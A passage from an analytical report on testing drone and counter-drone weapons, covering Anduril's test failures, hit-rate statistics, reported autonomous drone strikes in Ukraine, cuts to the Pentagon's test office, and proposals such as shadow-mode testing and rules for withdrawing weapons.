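The demand for interceptor drones doesn't show that buyers expect a high success rate either. According to Air Force Times, a Patriot missile costs over $3 million, an interceptor drone $3,000 to $5,000 and a Shahed as little as $35,000. Even if only one $5,000 interceptor in five hit, the defender would spend $25,000 for each Shahed destroyed, which is less than the Shahed cost Russia and less than 1% of the price of a Patriot. A country short of missiles might sensibly buy interceptors that usually miss, provided it had another defence behind them.

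### Anduril's drones in tests and in Ukraine

In November 2025 two press investigations described failures of equipment from Anduril, which makes the Altius. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cited an Air Force test summary of two Altius crashes at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that month. One Altius nosedived 8,000 feet (2.4 km) into the ground after a plane released it, and another spiralled down in a separate test. According to Sherwood News, the Wall Street Journal reported that a counter-drone system had crashed during a test that summer and started a 22-acre fire at a Californian airport.

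Anduril answered that it tests constantly and that failure is part of the process. "We do fail … a lot," it wrote in a statement quoted in Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. In one example it gave, checks before an Altius trial found that a software fault was making the launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers fixed the fault and the drone flew two days later. In an interview with Semafor, the chief executive, Brian Schimpf, also blamed the coverage on people whose industry Anduril was disrupting. Rivals may well have encouraged it, but the crashes still happened.

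The reply is right about development. A programme that never crashes anything is probably testing too gently, and two crashes can't be judged without knowing how many flights there were. Reuters couldn't find out how many Altius flights had failed. Anduril could have settled the matter by releasing its test results, but it gave only totals, such as thousands of tests a year and more than 2,000 hours of Altius flight.

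The argument is weaker for a product already on sale. Anduril had called the Altius battle-ready, and on the day of the Eglin event the Pentagon announced another purchase worth up to $50 million. The argument also doesn't cover failures in war. Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the conflict, and four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One source said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans.

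Anduril largely accepts this. It says Altius and Ghost both had trouble early in the war, when jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 percent. It says it then redesigned Ghost with Ukrainian advice. The new model, Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023. The company says an American brigade with Ghost X performed "300 percent more effectively" in an exercise than units without it, but that figure means little unless we know what it measures.

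Accounts differ on how well the Altius drone has performed in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces found it vulnerable to jamming and withdrew it. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with the Altius drones it had recently received for the Black Sea. Both accounts could be true, since the navy received its drones later and uses them over open water.

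The Altius has hit its target in every published range trial. At Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in September 2023, the Altius-700M hit its target directly on all six missions, three of them with live warheads, according to Anduril's account in The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target*. Six hits in six missions support a true hit rate above 61 percent. Anduril told C4ISRNET (2024) that the drone was accurate "against the chosen target set". *Drone Test*, a sceptical commentary, mocked the choice of a black cross on white desert as a target.

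The 100 percent from Utah and the 10 to 15 percent from Ukraine shouldn't be compared directly, because they aren't results for the same weapon. The lower figure covers many kinds of drone, and the first photographic evidence of an Altius in Ukraine showed the wreck of a smaller model, the 600M, according to DroneXL (2025).

Taiwan, which has bought the 600M, fired more than a dozen at targets at sea in June 2026 and announced a 100 percent hit rate. FTV News (2026) presented this as an answer to the reports from Ukraine. Thirteen hits out of 13 would support a true rate above 79 percent under the conditions of that exercise. But the complaint from Ukraine was about jamming, and the result doesn't address it unless Taiwan jammed the drones as hard as Russia does.

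### Does autonomy narrow the gap?

Software that steers a drone without a radio link should help most where jamming is worst. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The paper calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but that is true only if the original rate was near 20 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent, the midpoints of the two ranges, would be fivefold.

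An improvement this large is plausible if keeping control of the drone was the only step that usually failed. If everything else works on 75 percent of missions and the pilot keeps control on only a fifth of those, 15 percent succeed. Software that removes the need for a link would raise the success rate to 75 percent. However, units may save the more expensive autonomous drones for better targets and better pilots, which would exaggerate the software's effect. A fair test would assign drones with and without the software at random.

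The same paper gives a rare comparison: Ukrainian software recognises targets at up to 2 km in the best conditions and at 1 km on average in combat. Because this compares a maximum with an average, combat probably reduces the range by less than half. The shorter range matters because the pilot has to steer until the software recognises the target. If that happens at 1 km instead of 2, the drone needs a working link for another kilometre, close to the enemy, where jamming is often strongest.

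### Survivors, propaganda and missing attempts

The best-known combat stories are about machines that lasted. One Ukrainian unit used a single Termit robot for 18 supply trips in a month, according to the Lowy Institute. If each trip carried a 13 percent risk of losing the robot, robots would last between seven and eight trips on average. About 8 of every 100 identical robots would still survive 18 trips by luck, and soldiers would tell reporters about those robots.

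The account of the armed robot that held a position for 45 days calls for the same caution, since it comes from the corps that used the robot. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) adds that drones watched the area constantly and passed targets to a remote operator, so the robot was not fighting alone. To judge how often such a defence works, one would need to know how many other robots were sent to hold positions and were destroyed in the first week.

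People also sometimes repeat estimates as if they were results. According to War on the Rocks, the claim that robots cut losses by up to 30 percent comes from a 2024 Ukrainian General Staff model of what systematic use could achieve. The Modern War Institute, however, says the General Staff reported that robots have already reduced casualties by that much.

Governments at war have reason to publish good numbers, for morale and increasingly for exports. Ukraine's figures may still be accurate, but small changes in definition can inflate them. Its defence ministry reported stopping 80.2 percent of incoming air weapons in December 2025 and 89.9 percent in March 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). Russia mixes cheaper drones and decoys with its Shaheds to exhaust the defences. If Ukraine stopped 80 percent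 of armed drones and every decoy also counted as stopped, increasing the share of decoys from a fifth to half would raise the overall rate from 84 to 90 percent without any improvement in the defence.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimates that in some attacks of 100 to 200 drones a day, 40 to 50 percent of all drones and 70 to 80 percent of armed drones hit something. In some very large attacks, only 5 percent of all drones and 8 percent of armed drones did. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's statement that fewer than 10 percent of Shaheds hit their targets may be accurate for the nights with the largest attacks, but not for every night.

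Missing data on the number of attempts is the hardest gap to fill. Ukraine's security service announced in *SSU’s Alfa sets record for shooting down enemy aircraft-type UAVs* that one unit's interceptor crews had shot down 2,220 drones in 2025, with the highest "efficiency rate" of any unit. The total is impressive, but calculating a rate also requires the number of launches.

Supply records could provide a rough check, because a crew that misses still uses up an interceptor. Group 12, a Ukrainian research unit, put the number of drones shot down by interceptors in early 2026 at over 1,500, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian interceptor drones have already shot down about a third*. Even if that was a monthly total, a 60 percent success rate would imply only about 2,500 launches a month. The security council says Ukraine made 100,000 interceptors in a year, or more than 8,000 a month. Stockpiles,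 training and shots at other kinds of drone could explain the difference. If crews had launched all of them at the drones Group 12 was counting, the success rate would have been about 18 percent.

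## Should armies field weapons first and test them in combat?

Fielding first makes sense for a sensor or a supply robot, because most mistakes do little harm and engineers can often fix them within days. The case is much weaker for a weapon that chooses its own targets near civilians or friendly troops, since an army at war may take a long time to notice rare mistakes. Ukraine has made testing weapons at the front official policy. The United States has cut its independent test office and is pressing commanders to use counter-drone weapons sooner.

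### The case for speed

Drone designs can change several times during a long trial. If an army spent six months testing a turret against an enemy who changed drones every six weeks, the enemy would have changed drones four times by the end. A system already in use can adapt much sooner. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, detects drones and cruise missiles by sound. CSIS reports that when a new type appears, the team needs about a week to record enough of its sound to retrain the software, and then updates every station remotely.

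Troops also die while tests run. Suppose drones kill ten soldiers a month at an army's depots, and a new turret has a 50 percent chance of halving those deaths. A six-month trial would then mean 15 more deaths on average. But the turret might also have a hidden fault that kills four friendly soldiers or civilians a month. If the chance of that is 25 percent, fielding the turret at once adds an average of one death a month. If a trial would have found the fault, fielding first saves more lives only if the army notices the fault within 15 months.

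Rival armies won't wait either. In its 2026 paper on defining autonomy, CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because Russia learns from every engagement. Small Wars Journal's *CSIS Report* (2026) describes how Russia tries available AI tools in combat and then spreads the ones that work across its forces.

Combat also tests a weapon more realistically than any range can. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, has urged more arms makers to test in Ukraine. *NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine* quotes him as saying that the few who tried had either learned a lot or "decided to go home because they can't compete in that environment". Other buyers would benefit from knowing about those failures, but companies have little reason to publish them.

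### The case for testing first

Much of what a trial checks stays valid when the enemy changes drones, such as whether the stop button works and whether the limits on where the gun can point hold. An army could check these things in a few weeks, then measure the hit rate against the newest drone at the front.

Rare errors are hard to find in battle, even over many engagements. Ruling out an error that happens once in 1,000 passes takes about 3,000 error-free passes. Testers in a trial know what flew past, but if a turret at the front shoots down a friendly drone, the drone's pilot may only see the video stop and will probably blame jamming. The fault in the example above could easily last 15 months if units blamed enemy drones for the losses it caused.

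Combat also rarely provides a fair comparison. Commanders will tend to give new turrets to the best crews or the worst sectors.

The calculation above counts every death equally, which makes it too favorable to fielding first when civilians are close by. A malfunctioning turret endangers both the soldiers at a depot and the people in the next village, but the villagers may get no protection from it in return.

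Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed tests, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). The M16 is the clearer example of the risk of fielding weapons first, because soldiers discovered in combat that it jammed.

### How Ukraine tries new weapons at the front

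In July 2025 Brave1, a defence technology cluster backed by the Ukrainian government, launched Test in Ukraine, which lets foreign companies and allied governments send drones, jammers, ground vehicles and AI products for testing. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, a company can run its own tests with access to front-line users, or Brave1 can run them and send back a report with performance data and soldiers' comments. Euronews' *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* (2025) adds that Brave1 may also suggest changes to the product.

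Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called the country's approach "R&D on the battlefield" (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield*). Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the Brave1 program, promised that companies wouldn't have to wait months for test permits. Brave1 had 45 applications by August 2025 (Kohanets, 2025, *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones*). By May 2026, hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were running tests, some on the battlefield (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine emerges as global battlefield lab for next generation drone warfare*).

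Some of this testing takes place away from combat. The first foreign user, the German company Diehl, tried a ground vehicle at the Third Assault Brigade's training ground. It got advice from soldiers who use such vehicles in war, without sending an unproven machine to the front. This may be the most efficient part of the scheme, because a company can learn a great deal from an experienced crew in an afternoon. However, the reports go to the companies, and there seem to be no public failure rates.

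Ukraine also shares its data, which lets developers do some of the testing at a desk. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the country opened a portal giving allied governments and defence companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage, with over five terabytes added every day. According to a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), more than 100 companies use a Brave1 service with thermal and ordinary video of aerial targets, filmed by day and night in all weathers. A company that makes a counter-drone turret could run its recognition software on 1,000 hours of this video and count the false alarms before any live-fire test.

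The Ukrainian defence ministry takes some care with this data. Its Avengers team, which began as volunteers, built a large set of labelled footage and a second set for checking finished software. CSIS reports that the two sets don't overlap, and that the second includes tanks in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. Vetted companies can train their software on selected footage inside a protected system. These arrangements, made during a war, are close to what American test rules require.

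### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 10, 2026), listed by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), covers the attack near Bakhmut mentioned earlier. The test took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

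The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He made his name as a gamer and games entrepreneur before he joined a drone startup, writes craigssmith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. He described conditions that left nothing to an operator once the attack began:

- Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a setting called "Terminator mode".
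- They searched a defined area and attacked whatever their software recognised.
- They had no radio link, so nobody could see their video or call them back.

Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

That later flight is the only check anyone has described. It can show that there were bodies and a wrecked truck, but in a heavily contested area it would be hard to prove what killed the people and wrecked the truck. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the story. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

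His account is still plausible. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy, told Nover in an interview (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*) that a drone with one chip for recognising targets and another for flying could already attack by itself. Commanders didn't allow it because the software made too many mistakes. She also said that full autonomy was far from deployment, but a single test could still have taken place.

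If the test happened as described, it showed very little about the drones' reliability. Even if a separate drone hit each of the three known victims, the other seven drones are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, missed or found no target. An academic quoted by Tom's Hardware concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, but a test without a comparison group can't show that either.

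The test also didn't include the hardest problem, which is telling a soldier from a farmer or from a soldier who is surrendering, because the drones had orders to attack everything. Whoever chose the area had to be confident that only enemy combatants were in it, so any protection for other people came from that choice and not from the software.

Ukraine reportedly bans what these drones did. *Line Crossed?* describes a rule against fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The other Small Wars Journal article describes a broader ban on any use of AI in that stage, which can't be quite right, because Ukrainian software routinely steers drones into targets that an operator has chosen. The ban's legal basis is also uncertain. In 2025 CSIS found no Ukrainian law or policy that defined an autonomous weapon, and Bondar told Nover that the only relevant document was a white paper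 without legal force. The accounts of the ban don't give its date, so it is unclear whether the 2024 test violated it. Officials at the embassy event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Russia appears to have tested similar weapons on a city. On July 6, 2026, a drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts concluded that an experimental AI system had guided the drone without an operator. Ukraine said Russia had been testing such drones there since May.

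The evidence is better than for the Ukrainian test, because investigators had wreckage. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators also read the software of a drone from the attack, which contained terrain images for navigation and showed what kinds of target it could recognise. Reporters saw the remains of two such drones, though the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

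It is less clear that the software made a mistake. Investigators believe an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks an object there, such as a propane tank. If so, a person had already decided to attack a petrol station, and the drone may have hit what its programmers wanted. In that case, better recognition software wouldn't have saved anyone.

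Testing in combat also has a military disadvantage, because the enemy can collect weapons that fail and may be able to read their code. This doesn't usually happen on a test range. In this attack, some of the drones didn't explode, and the computer that investigators examined wasn't encrypted.

### Cuts at the American test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" affecting the department's ability to deploy the best weapons rapidly. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

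The order cut the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Warren's letter cites a larger starting figure, 126 authorised civilian posts, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some had to cover weapons outside their expertise. They told GAO that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These officials have an obvious interest in a bigger office, but they are also well placed to judge how the changes affected testing.

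Some of the posts came back. GAO's breakdown by area adds up to 30 civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The land warfare group, which would normally handle army turrets and ground vehicles, recovered least, going from 19 posts to 4 and then to 5. The office also cut the programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. Even so, it had almost four programmes per civilian post in January, compared with two or three before the cuts, depending on which starting figure is right.

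Critics of the staff cuts at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office mostly worry about losing an independent opinion. Two former Pentagon acquisition chiefs, Frank Kendall and William LaPlante, described the office as an "honest broker" and a "truth-teller" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. POGO, a watchdog group, notes in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the order also ended the use of contractors who had filled gaps in the staff's expertise. Former officials in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) were less worried. They thought second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer, since the armed services still run the tests.

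The critics have good grounds for saying that the department has not justified the cuts. Congress ordered the office to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had missed the deadline by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Warren and her colleagues wrote in August that the department had still supplied no analysis to support the cuts. They also complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. Those reports are among the few public sources that show when a weapon performed badly.

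The cuts may have had less effect than claimed on the newest counter-drone guns and interceptors, which the office's latest annual report didn't cover anyway. As of February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and quick purchases. Its staff told GAO that the services might use that route to avoid some operational tests. GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of such programmes. Such a requirement would do more for small autonomous weapons than restoring every lost post, if the restored staff went back to overseeing ships and aircraft.

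### JIATF 401 and the "risk of inaction"

Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), which the Pentagon set up in August 2025, coordinates counter-drone purchases and policy across the department and with other agencies and allies. It issued the common testing guidelines of March 2026 and ran the Bumblebee trials. In a memo dated November 5, 2026, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force.

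Vincent reports that Hegseth was responding to a growing number of unauthorised drones flying over American bases, some in coordinated groups. Hegseth called small uncrewed systems "the defining threat of our time" and wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against them. The memo, which updated instructions from late September, still provides for legal reviews, which go to the department's lawyers through the task force's legal adviser.

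There is a good argument for recording delays in approval, because without a record officials have a strong incentive to wait. An official who approves a shot that brings down an airliner will face an inquiry, but one who takes four months to approve a jammer may never hear about the drone it would have stopped.

But the memo, as Vincent describes it, calls for a record of refusals and not approvals, so mistaken approvals would go unrecorded. Suppose a base asks 20 times for permission to act against unidentified drones, and 2 of the drones are hostile. An official who refuses every time creates 20 entries, though 18 of the refusals were right, while one who approves every time creates none, even if the base brings down 18 harmless aircraft. A fairer record would include what each drone turned out to be and any shots that hit the wrong target.

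Under the memo, even pausing to make the phone call that could have saved the border agency's drone near Fort Hancock might count as a delay. The task force is also in an awkward position, because it tests and buys counter-drone weapons and now collects the evidence that people are too slow to use them.

### Limiting the place, the target or the number

An army can test a weapon in combat in one area before releasing it everywhere. Meduza, citing Fedorov, reports that Ukraine is using Russian-occupied Crimea to test AI systems that select their own targets. No deaths had been reported as of August 2026. The location protects Ukrainian soldiers, since few if any are nearby, but it does much less to protect the civilians who live there.

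Air defences often limit the type of target a weapon can attack. For example, the American exemption for supervised guns applies only if they fire solely at equipment, which makes a wrong shot less likely to kill someone directly. An army can also limit the number of weapons it fields. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in all, so about one in 200 had the new software. Price and supply probably explain the small share better than caution does, but a small batch still limits the harm from a bad version.

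A geographical limit on a weapon depends on accurate navigation. If jamming throws off a drone's position estimate by 3 km, the drone may search a village while its software places it over the permitted field. Testers can check for this error on a range before the weapon goes near the front.

### Logging what the weapon did

Ukraine logs many piloted missions well. Its VEZHA video system lets several people watch the same drone feed and mark tanks, strikes and destroyed vehicles, which then appear on a shared map. An autonomous drone that cuts its link and then explodes may leave neither video nor an operator's log, as Small Wars Journal points out. A second drone could film the attack from a distance, but near Chasiv Yar the piloted drones apparently arrived only after the attack.

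It is much easier to recover data from turrets, because they usually survive the engagement. They should record every object they track, including the ones they ignore, because testers can't identify missed drones or calculate a false alarm rate from a log of shots alone.

Evaluators also need access to the logs. When the Pentagon stopped a support contract as part of the 2025 cuts, DOT&E's staff had trouble getting test data for about two months because the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses managed it. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository for test data.

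### Permission in stages

Ukraine has mostly added autonomy one function at a time, starting with navigation and target recognition, while people still decide whether to attack. In December 2024, its forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of ground robots and small drones but no infantry. CSIS treats this as a step towards autonomous operations, but people still controlled the machines remotely.

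Testing weapons in combat has already revealed at least one dangerous error. Bondar told Nover that recognition software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, and the people who saw the mistake concluded that they couldn't leave such decisions to a machine.

An army could use the same idea more systematically by running a turret in shadow mode, where the software records what it would have shot while a gunner makes the real decisions. Ten turrets could record 3,000 encounters with friendly drones in a month without the software shooting any down. Shadow mode can't show whether the gun would have hit or how the enemy would respond, but it is the cheapest way to get realistic data on mistaken targets, and it doesn't delay giving troops the gun.

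If an army doesn't have enough turrets for every depot, it could choose by lottery which depots get them first, and the depots still without one would provide the missing comparison group. Suppose 50 of 100 attacking drones get through at depots without a turret and 30 of 100 at depots with one. If the attacks are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. No army is publicly known to have tried this with an autonomous weapon, and commanders of badly threatened depots would understandably object.

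CSIS wants the US military to experiment with autonomy now, but in its own exercises, with an evaluation after each mission as the software gets more freedom. In December 2025, GAO recommended a similar approach for weapons programmes generally, in which the Pentagon would bring in testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. GAO said the Pentagon agreed fully with 7 of its 13 recommendations, agreed partly with 5 and rejected one. Eight months later, Senator Warren's office wrote that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of the recommendations.

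### Taking a weapon back

All of these arrangements depend on someone being willing to withdraw a weapon that performs badly. Putting Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 was only a half-measure and didn't prevent the second shootdown of a friendly aircraft. A better example is Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's decision to cancel the Sergeant York in 1985 after poor results in operational tests, though the government had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

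It helps to set the rule for pulling a weapon back before a unit comes to rely on it. Suppose an army accepts one mistaken shot per 1,000 friendly drones, and decides to return a turret to shadow mode if it fires on four or more of the first 1,000 friendly drones that pass. A turret that just meets the standard would break this rule only about 2 percent of the time. One with five times the error rate would break it about 73 percent of the time. A stricter rule would catch more bad turrets, but would also remove more good ones from depots that need them.

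Withdrawal works best for turrets and reusable vehicles, whose software the army can switch off or replace overnight. It can also work for attack drones still in their boxes, but not for one that has already cut its radio link and started searching for a target.
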